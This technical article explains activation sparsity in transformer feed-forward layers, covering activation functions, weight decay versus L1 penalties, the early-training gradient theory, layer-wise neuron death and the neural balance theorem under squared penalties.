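# Activation sparsity and neuron concentration in transformers trained with weight decay

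## Neurons, weight decay and the three claims about sparsity

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Much of its computation takes place in feed-forward layers, which consist of thousands of units called neurons. In a trained transformer, most of these neurons may be inactive for a given token. Li, You and colleagues found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2023) that only about 3% of them are active on average in T5, a language model from Google, although nobody designed the model to work this way.

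Researchers disagree about what causes activation sparsity. One explanation is that gradients early in training switch neurons off. Another is that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, acts as an implicit penalty on neurons. A third is that training favours solutions that tolerate small perturbations, and inactive neurons help make a solution tolerant. It is a separate question whether sparse activity means that a particular behaviour of the model depends on only a few neurons.

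That question matters to interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a model does from its internal parts, because a behaviour that depended on only a few neurons would be far easier to find, check and switch off. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) matched single neurons to text patterns that people can recognise. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that such neurons are almost as interpretable as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activity in more readable terms.

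### The feed-forward layer as a sum of neurons

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a stack of blocks in which a feed-forward layer follows attention. Attention updates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector x separately, with the same weights at every position, so it moves no information between tokens. A residual connection adds the layer's output to x, and the next attention layer uses the updated vectors.

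The usual way to write the layer is as two matrix multiplications with an activation function between them. The same calculation, regrouped neuron by neuron, is

f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)

Each neuron i has a vector of input weights wᵢ and a vector of output weights vᵢ, both with the same number of entries as x. The neuron's pre-activation is the dot product wᵢ·x, which is large when x points in much the same direction as wᵢ. The activation function σ turns the pre-activation into the neuron's output. The layer multiplies each vᵢ by its neuron's output and sums the results over all neurons. Geva and colleagues describe the layer as a memory in which wᵢ is a key that matches some pattern in the text and vᵢ is the value that the match retrieves.

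The original version also adds a learned constant, or bias, to each pre-activation and to the final sum. Many later models leave biases out, as does the formula above. In the original model, x had 512 entries and each layer had 2,048 neurons. In the base version of T5, x has 768 entries and each layer has 3,072 neurons. Both models have four neurons per entry. At that ratio, each feed-forward layer has 8d² weights for vectors of length d, compared with 4d² for attention, so feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters by Geva and colleagues' count.

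The layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so if σ(wᵢ·x) is zero for a token, neuron i is silent and deleting it would not change the layer's output for that token. A neuron that fires can also contribute little or nothing, if vᵢ is zero or close to it, but it is still counted as active.

### Which activation functions give exact zeros

The activation function σ determines whether a neuron's output is exactly zero over a range of inputs. ReLU, used in the original transformer, returns the pre-activation z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Squared ReLU squares that result. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) found it through an automated search for transformers that need less compute to train. GELU and SiLU are smooth functions similar to ReLU. GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal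 variable falls below z. SiLU multiplies z by sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1 as z grows.

| Function | σ(z) | Output at z = 2 | Output at z = −3 | Exactly zero for all negative z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, z)² | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | 1.95 | −0.004 | No |
| SiLU | z·sigmoid(z) | 1.76 | −0.14 | No |

The two smooth functions approach zero for strongly negative inputs without reaching it. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, put the minimum of SiLU at about −0.28, near z = −1.28. SiLU is strictly negative for every negative input, which *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) uses in its proofs. SiLU is the β = 1 case of z·sigmoid(βz), a family which Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017)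 named Swish in *Searching for Activation Functions*. As β grows, Swish approaches ReLU, so a network with a very large β could have almost no activations that are exactly zero and still behave much like a ReLU network.

A ReLU neuron without a bias fires for exactly half of all possible directions of x, because wᵢ·x is positive on one side of a plane through the origin and negative on the other. If such a neuron fires on only 3% of tokens, it must be because of how real token vectors are distributed relative to wᵢ.

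Many current models use gated layers, in which each neuron has a second vector of input weights, uᵢ. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, defined several of these. In the one called SwiGLU the layer computes

f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ · SiLU(wᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x)

so that the SiLU term scales the linear term uᵢ·x up or down. ReGLU puts ReLU in the place of SiLU and gives exact zeros wherever wᵢ·x is negative. SwiGLU does not, and neither does GEGLU, the version with GELU. So and colleagues point out that squared ReLU is what ReGLU becomes when uᵢ and wᵢ are the same vector. Gated layers have three weight matrices where the older design has two, and Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count level. Raw neuron counts from gated and ungated models are thus not directly comparable.

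The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Activation sparsity is the share of neurons in a layer with zero output for a given token. In SwiGLU models almost no neurons output exactly zero, so measuring sparsity requires a cut-off below which an output counts as negligible, and the result depends on that cut-off. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their image models by replacing GELU with ReLU.

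Some newer models still produce exact zeros. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a language model of that name, describes mixture-of-experts layers with squared ReLU and no biases. In these layers, a router sends each token to a few of many separate feed-forward blocks. This routing sparsity is a design decision, and we can't infer from it how many neurons fire inside the blocks that the router picks.

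### Weight decay, AdamW and the L1 penalty

At each training step the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, computes the gradient of the loss (the measure of the model's error) and moves every weight a little way against it. Weight decay adds a simpler change, which is to multiply every weight by a number just below 1. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, start from the rule

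θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, α for the learning rate and λ for the rate of decay. A weight that gets no support from the gradient shrinks exponentially. For a neuron this means that wᵢ and vᵢ both fade unless the loss keeps rebuilding them.

Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to L2 regularisation, a penalty on squared weights. The gradient of the penalty (λ′/2)Σθ² is λ′θ, so a step of size α subtracts αλ′θ, which equals the decay term when λ′ = λ/α. Many software libraries therefore use the terms "L2 regularisation" and "weight decay" interchangeably.

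The match breaks down for Adam, the optimiser from which most language-model training descends. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average r of its square, and divides the weight's step by √r. If the squared penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the pull of the penalty too. Take two weights of equal size, one with typical gradients of 0.1 and the other with typical gradients of 0.001. Provided the penalty is small, it pulls on the second weight roughly a hundred times as hard as on the first, which nobody intended. Loshchilov and Hutter's remedy, AdamW, takes the decay out of the gradient step:

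θ ← θ − η·m/(√r + ε) − ηλθ

Here η is the learning rate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Weight decay now shrinks every weight by the same fraction, ηλ, regardless of its past gradients.

The formula follows the convention of PyTorch, a widely used software library, in which the decay factor per step is 1 minus the learning rate times the coefficient, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) sets out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay for language models. With that value and a learning rate of 0.0003, each step removes only 0.003% of a weight, and a weight without any gradient takes about 23,000 steps to halve. The training runs in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) use 0.1 with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, but exempt the normalisation weights and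 the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. The feed-forward matrices, which hold wᵢ and vᵢ, do decay.

Loshchilov and Hutter proved that when an optimiser scales the gradients of different weights differently, as AdamW does, no coefficient makes the ordinary squared penalty equivalent to decoupled weight decay. If the scaling factors sⱼ stayed fixed, AdamW would act like a penalty on Σ sⱼθⱼ², which penalises weights with a history of large gradients more heavily. In practice the factors change at every step, so this is only a guide. A theorem about sparsity under the plain squared penalty therefore does not automatically apply to a model trained with AdamW.

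An L1 penalty adds μΣ|θ| to the loss. It pulls every nonzero weight toward zero with the same strength, μ, whereas the pull of weight decay shrinks in proportion to the weight. Suppose a single weight has the data loss ½(θ − a)², which is lowest at θ = a. Adding (λ/2)θ² moves the minimum to a/(1 + λ), which is closer to zero but not zero unless a is zero. Adding μ|θ| moves the minimum toward zero by μ, or to exactly zero if |a| ≤ μ. With λ and μ both at 0.1, a weight of 1 ends up at 0.91 under the squared penalty and 0.90 under L1, but a weight of 0.05 ends up at 0.045 under the squared penalty and at zero under L1.

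Squared penalties also favor spreading weight across several parameters. If two weights of 0.5 can replace one weight of 1, the squared penalty falls from 1 to 0.5, while the L1 penalty stays the same. In linear models, weight decay's squared penalty shrinks weights without producing zeros, which Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, call well known. They argue that networks of ReLU neurons behave differently, because each neuron combines input weights with output weights.

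Both penalties, as written above, act on weights. Weight sparsity (many weights at or near zero) is different from activation sparsity, and a layer with no zero weights can still have 97% of its neurons inactive on each token. Researchers who want to encourage activation sparsity directly can apply the L1 penalty to the neurons' outputs.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Calling a transformer sparse can mean that few neurons fire per token, that a layer uses few distinct neurons across all tokens, or that few neurons produce a given behaviour. Two hypothetical layers show how much these claims differ.

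Layers A and B each have 1,000 neurons. In layer A, each neuron fires on 3% of tokens. In layer B, 30 neurons fire on every token and the other 970 never fire. Both layers average 30 active neurons per token, so both have 97% activation sparsity.

Suppose an engineer wants to make both layers smaller. In layer B, 970 terms of the sum are always zero, so the engineer can delete those neurons without changing the output on any token. Neurons that fire on no input, or almost none, are called dead. Layer A has no dead neurons. If the engineer keeps any 30 of its neurons and deletes the rest, the average number of active neurons per token falls from 30 to 0.9.

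If layer B uses ReLU, it also loses its nonlinearity. A ReLU neuron that always fires outputs its pre-activation unchanged, so the 30 working neurons compute a linear function of x. In layer A, different tokens switch on different sets of neurons, so the layer can apply a different linear function for each set.

The per-token average does not distinguish layer A from layer B, and Li and colleagues raise this possibility about their own averages. To distinguish the layers, we need each neuron's firing rate over a large sample of tokens. Even then, a neuron that never fires can be called dead only for that sample. One that is inactive over a million tokens of English prose may fire on Korean or computer code.

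The average and the firing rates don't show how many neurons a particular behaviour depends on. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", one of the roughly 30 active neurons in layer A might provide nearly all of the layer's support for that answer, and switching it off would change the answer. Or all of them might contribute slightly, so that losing any one would hardly matter. In layer B, too, the behaviour could depend on anywhere from one to all of the 30 working neurons.

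Activation sparsity limits how many neurons can contribute to the computation for one token in one layer, since inactive neurons add nothing there. But the limit rises quickly for a behaviour like recalling capitals, which covers many prompts. Each prompt has its own set of active neurons, and together those sets could include all 1,000 neurons in layer A. A model also has many layers, and it may represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, which is called superposition.

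Neuron concentration is the degree to which a behaviour depends on a small number of neurons. Measuring it requires an intervention. The standard one is ablation, in which the researcher switches neurons off, or fixes them at their average output, and checks whether the behaviour changes. Counting active neurons isn't enough, because a neuron can fire strongly and change the vector without affecting the model's answer.

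## The view that early training switches neurons off

Before training, about half of a ReLU transformer's activations are nonzero, because random weights produce roughly equal numbers of positive and negative pre-activations. By the end of training, only a few percent are nonzero. One explanation is that the decisive change happens at the very start of training. While a neuron's output weights are still random, its firing adds noise to the network's predictions, and gradient descent reduces this noise by lowering the neuron's activation. Li and colleagues offered this explanation as speculation and supported it with measurements of trained models, experiments on random data and a short theorem.

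### How sparse trained transformers are

Li and colleagues trained T5-Base to fill in deleted stretches of text from C4, a large collection of web pages. The average share of nonzero activations across its layers fell from about 50% to 2.7%, or roughly 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. The sparsest layer ended at 1.1% and the densest at 12.0%. The figures were almost the same for text the model had not trained on. In a Vision Transformer (ViT), which classifies images by treating small patches as tokens, the average was 6.3%.

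The researchers recorded how often each neuron in T5's first encoder layer fired over 409,600 tokens (800 passages of 512 tokens) to check whether a few neurons accounted for all the activation. A few neurons fired about half the time, but about 93.5% fired on less than 10% of tokens. No neuron was dead. Even the least active one fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or about four times in the sample, and 99% of neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens. The other layers looked similar. T5 therefore resembles layer A in the earlier example.

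Larger models were sparser still. When Li and colleagues varied only the depth of T5, many middle layers of a 32-layer model had less than 1% of their neurons active, while no layer of the shallower models was that sparse. When they varied only the number of neurons per layer, wider layers had a smaller percentage of their neurons active but more active neurons per token.

Whether size itself matters is less clear. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and similar ratios of width to depth. As training data increased, the models approached a limiting sparsity that hardly depended on their size, though the smaller ones approached it sooner. The researchers counted neurons as inactive if they contributed little, not only if their output was exactly zero, and set the cutoff at the point where skipping these neurons made perplexity,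 a measure of prediction error, 1% worse.

The shapes of the models may explain much of the disagreement. T5-Large, T5-3B and T5-11B all use token vectors of length 1,024, but they have 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 neurons per layer, respectively. The largest T5 models get most of their size from wide feed-forward layers, and width by itself lowers the percentage of active neurons. It is therefore safer to associate sparsity with width than with overall model size.

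### Training on random labels and random images

The sparsity may come from the data. Text and images are highly structured, so a model might need only a few neurons to describe any one example. Li and colleagues tested three versions of this idea on ViT, using ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes.

The first test replaced 50%, 70% or 100% of the labels with random ones. If the labels' structure produced the sparsity, activations should have become dense. Instead, the share of active neurons fell as the proportion of random labels rose to 70%. With all labels random, the first five layers became sparser and the other seven denser. Every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active, so sparsity does not require meaningful labels.

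In the second test, the researchers trained ViT on images made of random pixels to check whether the sparsity came from the structure of natural images, which vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. The first four layers became sparser than with real images and the last few became denser. Every layer again stayed below 10%, so the structure of natural images can't fully explain the sparsity.

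Their third test concerned spare capacity. A large network can memorise even a random training set, and it might do so with few neurons active at a time. The researchers generated a new random image and label for every training example, so no pair was repeated and the network had nothing to memorise. The first four layers again became sparser. The next four were considerably denser, with nearly 10% to 20% of neurons active, still far below the 50% at the start.

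All three properties of the data affect how sparse each layer becomes, and none is necessary for sparsity to appear. This is good evidence that something in the training process causes sparsity, but it doesn't show that early gradients are the cause, because the ViT recipe also includes weight decay and these experiments changed only the data. Explanations based on weight decay or on tolerance to perturbation are also consistent with the results.

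With unlimited random data, there is nothing to predict, so the best answer is the same for every image, and a network can give a constant answer by silencing its neurons. Li and colleagues trained much simpler networks, with one hidden layer, on endless random images in ten random classes. These networks performed at chance level (10% correct) and had almost no active neurons. Capacity does matter, at least in small networks. On a fixed random dataset, the share of active neurons was low in networks too narrow to fit the data, rose as they became wide enough to fit it, and fell again as they became wider still.

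### Why the first gradients turn neurons down

The theorem concerns a network whose last two steps are a ReLU and a matrix of output weights. Write pᵢ for the pre-activation of neuron i, vᵢ for its output weights and y for the correct answer. The network's output and its squared-error loss are

f = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(pⱼ)  and  ℓ = ½‖f − y‖²

Suppose neuron i is active, so pᵢ is positive. The slope of ReLU is then 1, and a small increase in pᵢ moves the output by the same amount times vᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to pᵢ is

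∂ℓ/∂pᵢ = (f − y)·vᵢ

Substituting the sum for f and separating out neuron i's own term gives

∂ℓ/∂pᵢ = pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ σ(pⱼ) vⱼ·vᵢ − y·vᵢ

Now average over the random draw of the output weights, writing E for the average. At initialisation these weights have mean zero and don't depend on the correct answer, so the last term averages to zero. The output weights of different neurons are uncorrelated, so the middle term averages to zero too. What remains is

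E[∂ℓ/∂pᵢ] = pᵢ E‖vᵢ‖²

This is positive whenever the neuron is active and its output weights are not all zero, so on average gradient descent lowers pᵢ.

In a numerical example with a network of one neuron and one output, p is 2, the correct answer y is 3, and v is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Output weight v | Output f | Error f − y | Gradient on p | Effect of descent on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
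| +1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | Raises it |
| −1 | −2 | −5 | 5 | Lowers it |

The average gradient is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, which matches p·E[v²] = 2 × 1. The neuron with v = +1 moves the output in the right direction, so gradient descent increases its activation. Descent decreases the activation of the neuron with v = −1, which moves the output in the wrong direction and has a gradient five times as large. The theorem covers only the average gradient, so some neurons can become more active even at the first step.

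The reason is easier to see from the loss averaged over random output weights, which is ½‖y‖² + ½Σⱼ σ(pⱼ)² E‖vⱼ‖². Every active neuron increases this average, because its output weights are as likely to push the answer in the wrong direction as in the right one.

Language models train with cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the model gives to the correct token. Li and colleagues proved that the expected gradient on an active neuron is also positive under this loss, provided that the entries of the output weights are independent, have mean zero and are not always zero. The label again averages out, which leaves the match between the neuron's output weights and the predicted probabilities. An active neuron creates this match by raising the probability of the classes whose scores it increases most. For example, if a neuron with p = 2 adds +2 or −2 to the score of one of two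 equally likely classes, the probability of that class becomes 0.88 or 0.12. The corresponding gradient terms are +0.88 and −0.12, which average to 0.38.

A neuron can have a lower pre-activation and still be active. The expected gradient is proportional to the pre-activation p, so it shrinks as p approaches zero, and for a single token small steps would reduce p without making it negative. Scaling down the input weights of a neuron without a bias doesn't make it active less often either, so sparsity requires pre-activations to shift downward across many tokens. This can happen if the tokens' vectors share a common direction, because a weight change that lowers the pre-activation on one token then lowers it on the others too.

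### From lower activations to drifting weights

Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, supply a version of that missing step for stacks of ReLU layers. They first extend the theorem to any layer. For one fixed input, every later ReLU either passes on its pre-activation or blocks it, so the later layers together act like a single matrix of output weights. The researchers prove that the inner products between different neurons' output weights in this matrix are zero or positive on average, which is enough even if the weights are correlated. The other active neurons then add to the gradient on pᵢ or leave it unchanged. For cross-entropy, the result is an approximation that holds while the network's outputs are close to zero.

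The gradient for the weight that connects unit k to unit i is the gradient on pᵢ multiplied by the output of k. If k is a ReLU unit, its output is never negative, so the product is positive on average and gradient descent lowers the weight. Repeated updates across a layer make its weights drift below zero. Negative weights on non-negative inputs give negative pre-activations, which ReLU sets to zero. Shvetsov and colleagues describe the process as a self-reinforcing loop.

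The drift occurred in a small five-layer network trained on pairs of random inputs and random targets, so it doesn't depend on structure in the data. It appeared with ReLU and, more weakly, with GELU and SiLU. The first layer did not drift, which the argument predicts because that layer's inputs are the data, which take both signs.

The drift also happens fast. Shvetsov and colleagues tracked a similar network as it trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Gradients were largest in about the first 100 steps, and the drift slowed around when the gradients shrank. With momentum optimisers, which carry part of each step into the next, the weights moved quickly and then levelled off, while with plain gradient descent they moved slowly and steadily. Higher learning rates made the drift larger. This fits Li and colleagues' observation that their networks with one hidden layer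 became sparser when trained at a higher rate.

The most striking case is GPT-nano, a language model with 124 million parameters. After Shvetsov and colleagues trained it with ReLU and no weight decay, 89.0% of its pre-activations were negative, so weight decay did not cause its sparsity.

The claim that the process reinforces itself is one of two parts of the argument that are weaker than they look. In the formula, the push on each neuron grows with the activity of the neurons around it, so silencing neurons ought to weaken the push. An experiment in the same paper confirms this. Shvetsov and colleagues trained a three-layer network on random data and kept only the largest 10%, 25%, 75% or 90% of activations. The drift was stronger when they kept more activations. With 10%, the average gradient was close to zero and the weights hardly moved. The process therefore limits itself, which may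 be part of why it settles.

The drift of weights below zero requires non-negative inputs. In a transformer's feed-forward layer, only the output weights vᵢ receive such inputs, and Shvetsov and colleagues note that they do so in every block. The input weights wᵢ, which determine whether a neuron fires, receive token vectors with entries of both signs. A drift in vᵢ does not by itself make wᵢ·x negative. The gradient could still make wᵢ·x negative by pushing wᵢ away from a direction that most token vectors share, but this is a different claim from a general drift of weights below zero.

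There is direct evidence that pre-activations in transformers fall early in training, whatever the cause. Li and colleagues plotted them for the first and last layers of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The pre-activations were centred on zero at the start, and their average quickly became negative. By the end of training, fewer than 10% of activations were nonzero.

### Sparsity and neuron death, layer by layer

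Activation sparsity can differ greatly between layers, although a theorem about the average neuron gives no reason to expect this. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model on C4 with 32,768 ReLU neurons in each layer. They counted the neurons that fired on a single token, at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, and at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. The first three columns of figures are for the trained model, and the last is for the first batch of training.

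| Layer | Active per token (%) | Active per sequence (%) | Active per batch (%) | Active in the first training batch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 | 97.0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 93.2 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 58.8 | 71.0 | 90.9 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 54.2 | 73.0 | 89.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 50.7 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 58.0 | 95.6 | 87.5 |

Layers 1 and 6 have similar activation sparsity, but their activity is distributed differently across neurons. In layer 6, nearly every neuron fires somewhere in the batch, but most fire rarely. Of the neurons that fire in a sequence, half fire on no more than about 0.6% of its tokens. In layer 1, 87% of the neurons don't fire once in 8,192 tokens, and the rest fire often. Layer 1 is close to layer B of the earlier example. The number of active neurons in layer 6 grew during training, because 12.2% of its neurons were silent in the first batch and became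 active later.

The first layer of T5 had no dead neurons, and the smaller sample here does not explain the difference. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens, as 99% of T5's did, would almost certainly appear in a batch of 8,192, so the models themselves must differ. Width may be the reason, since Wild and Anderson gave each layer more than ten times as many neurons as T5-Base has. The 13.3% that their first layer still uses is about 4,400 neurons, more than an entire T5-Base layer. When they compared widths, wider layers used a smaller share of their neurons both per token and per batch. Depth had no clear effect on the share active per token, which is another reason to be cautious about the claim that deeper models are sparser.

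The most important evidence on the early-training view is when neurons became inactive. The share of neurons active per token fell early, starting in layer 6 and moving down the network in nearly perfect order. This is consistent with the original theorem, which is about the layer next to the output, although the theorem doesn't give rates for comparing layers. But Wild and Anderson saw very few neurons go silent across the whole batch in the first 8,000 steps, followed by a sharp increase, especially in layer 1. The theorem is about the first gradient step, so it can't easily explain why neurons stop firing thousands of steps later.

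The usual explanation for dead neurons, that an unusual batch produces a large gradient and pushes a neuron so far below zero that it never fires again, doesn't seem to account for the silent neurons either. Wild and Anderson argue that this should happen most often while the learning rate is highest, but few neurons in their model died during that period. Their comparison of separate runs fits this argument less well. With peak learning rates of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, the first layer ended up using 37.4%, 24.8% and 13.3% of its neurons, so higher rates went with more silent neurons. At 0.005, though, the share in use rose to 19.9%.

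They also tested whether the model still needed the silent neurons. At step 50,000 of a million, about 30% of all neurons had not fired in the current batch. Forcing these neurons to stay at zero for the rest of training made no statistical difference to accuracy, whereas performance collapsed when the same proportion of neurons was disabled at random. Training had therefore already determined by step 50,000 which neurons the model could do without.

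In a follow-up experiment, Wild and Anderson tested whether the model had too many neurons to begin with. They trained a new model and gave each layer only as many neurons as the same layer had ended up using in an earlier run. The first layer, cut from 32,768 neurons to 7,455, used 18.2% of them, compared with 22.7% before the cut. The other layers also used about the same fractions as before, and the smaller model performed substantially worse. These results are evidence against the idea that the original model simply had too many neurons. Wild and Anderson suggest that only a certain fraction of randomly initialised neurons start out in a position that is useful to a given layer. If so, the starting weights strongly influence which neurons survive, even though the others die later.

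### What the proof leaves unexplained

The theorem assumes that output weights are random and unrelated to the correct answers, but the first training step makes them depend on those answers. In the numerical case above, descent updates v as well as p. With a learning rate of 0.1, the neuron with v = +1 moves to v = 1.2 and p = 2.1, and the one with v = −1 moves to v = 0 and p = 1.5. The gradients on p are now about −0.58 and 0, so their average has gone from 2 to about −0.29, and descent will now raise p on average. The change takes longer in a real network because many examples produce conflicting gradients, but it happens for the same reason. Training makes the output weights useful, and neuron firing can then reduce the loss.

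Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objects that the proof covers only the last layer and the first training step. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeat the objection in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, noting that the sparse models are deep and trained for very many steps. The extension to any layer by Shvetsov and colleagues addresses the objection about depth, but not the one about the number of training steps.

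For later steps, Shvetsov and colleagues argue informally that most of the drift happens while the model is still mostly wrong, because gradients are largest then. By the time the output weights fit the labels, the gradients are too small to undo it. This is a reasonable account of why an early shift would last, but it doesn't show that the shift is large enough to explain the 97% sparsity of T5. Their plain five-layer network reached only about 60% in 1,000 steps.

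Measurements over longer runs suggest that the first steps do a large part of the work but not all of it. In T5 the share of active neurons dropped quickly and then stayed fairly stable. Luo and colleagues found a slow further decline in their ReLU models, which they describe with the formula

A(D) = exp(−cDᵅ + b) + A₀

where A is the share of active neurons, D is the amount of training data, A₀ is the limit that the share approaches, and b, c and α are fitted constants. A model with 2.4 billion parameters, trained on nearly 800 billion tokens, followed a similar curve towards a sparsity of 93.52%. In their SiLU models the share of active neurons rose with more data instead. If the first gradients alone fixed the level of sparsity, it should not keep moving in either direction.

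Sparsity can also fail to appear where the theorem applies. MLP-Mixer is an image model that replaces attention with a second kind of feed-forward layer, which mixes information between patches. Li and colleagues found that more than 50% of the activations in these mixing layers were nonzero after training, while the model's ordinary feed-forward layers became sparse. They suspect that the mixing layers, with 384 neurons each, are too narrow. They may be right, but the theorem has no condition on width, so a positive expected gradient at the start of training is evidently not enough to make a layer sparse.

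### Batch normalisation and skip connections

If a downward shift in pre-activations causes the sparsity, recentring them should prevent it. Batch normalisation recentres each pre-activation by subtracting its average over the current batch, then divides by the spread and applies a learned scale and shift. Shvetsov and colleagues conclude that it disrupts the drift. Li and colleagues found that removing it made little difference to sparsity.

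The two conclusions come from different comparisons. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image network, with and without batch normalisation on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k. A ResNet trains poorly without normalisation, so for the unnormalised network they cut the learning rate to a tenth and gave each residual branch a multiplier that starts at zero. They also trained a normalised network at the lower rate, to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of normalisation. Sparsity changed significantly in only a few layers.

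Shvetsov and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 and found that 43.6% of its pre-activations were negative, compared with 70.8% in a plain network and 79.8% in MaxViT, an image model that combines convolution with attention. They didn't test a ResNet without batch normalisation, so the low figure could come from another feature of the architecture. The figure may also be unstable, since they report 43.0% for a ResNet with GELU in one experiment and 58.3% in another.

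The study that changed only the normalisation, apart from the adjustments needed to train without it, is the better evidence, and theory gives its result some support. Batch normalisation subtracts the average and then adds a learned shift, whose gradient is the sum of the gradients on the pre-activations. If those gradients are positive on average at the start of training, gradient descent also lowers the shift. Recentring may therefore change how the network becomes sparse without preventing sparsity.

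For transformers, the position of the normalisation matters more than its type. Transformers normalise the token vector before multiplying it by the input weights, and nothing recentres the pre-activations afterwards. Shvetsov and colleagues tested this arrangement in their plain network. Without normalisation, 70.8% of pre-activations were negative, compared with 68.6% with layer normalisation, which subtracts each vector's mean, and 68.4% with RMSNorm, which rescales the vector without subtracting the mean. They write that layer normalisation suppresses the drift, but these figures are little evidence that it reduces negative pre-activations.

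The MaxViT results raise further doubt that weights drifting below zero are the general cause of negative pre-activations. With GELU and SiLU, the model's average weight drifted slightly upward, but about 70% of its pre-activations were negative.

Conversely, weights can drift without making a network sparser when it has skip connections, also called residual connections. When Shvetsov and colleagues added one to their plain ReLU network and trained it on CIFAR-10, the weights drifted much as before, but sparsity fell from about 60% to about 40%, below the 50% that random weights normally give. Li and colleagues removed the skip connection around a single feed-forward layer of T5-Large. That layer's sparsity then followed a very different course during training, while the other layers changed much less.

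Transformers have a skip connection around every feed-forward layer, and they are far sparser than the plain networks in which the drift is easiest to see. In GPT-nano, 89% of pre-activations were below zero. Early gradients may well start the decline in transformers, but some other feature of these models or their training must make it much larger than in a plain ReLU network.

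## The view that weight decay favours few neurons

Weight decay is one candidate for that other feature. It isn't necessary, since GPT-nano became sparse without it, but it could add to whatever begins early in training. Besides making weights smaller, weight decay can remove some ReLU neurons completely, because at the minimum of the training objective, a penalty on the squares of all the weights is equivalent to an L1-type penalty on whole neurons.

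The argument applies to the squared penalty, which AdamW only approximates. It concerns how many distinct neurons a layer uses. A removed neuron never fires, but the argument doesn't determine how often the remaining neurons fire.

### The cheapest version of a neuron

ReLU is homogeneous of degree one, which means that multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. We can therefore multiply a neuron's input weights w by c and divide its output weights v by c without changing what the neuron adds to the layer:

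(v/c) σ(cw·x) = (v/c) · c · σ(w·x) = v σ(w·x)

The loss stays the same, but the sum of squared weights changes. Suppose w has length 4 and v has length 1. Half the sum of their squared lengths is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5. With c = ½, both lengths become 2 and half the sum falls to (4 + 4)/2 = 4.

To find the cheapest version in general, rewrite the cost as

½(‖w‖² + ‖v‖²) = ‖w‖‖v‖ + ½(‖w‖ − ‖v‖)²

Rescaling a neuron never changes the product ‖w‖‖v‖, so its penalty is smallest when the two lengths are equal, and that smallest penalty is the product. If a ReLU neuron had input and output weights of different lengths, rescaling it would lower the penalty without changing the loss. A network that minimises the loss plus the squared penalty must therefore have ‖w‖ = ‖v‖ for every ReLU neuron. Parhi and Nowak call this the neural balance theorem.

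Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PathProx*, prove the balance condition for homogeneous units in any architecture, including the channels of convolutional networks. If a neuron has a bias, the bias scales along with w. Transformers are convenient because each weight in a feed-forward layer belongs to a single neuron. In an ordinary deep network, each inner weight is an output weight of one neuron and an input weight of another, so the balance conditions of different layers are linked.

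Even very weak weight decay favours some solutions over others with the same loss. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves that as the decay coefficient goes to zero, the minimisers approach the smallest weights that achieve the lowest possible loss.

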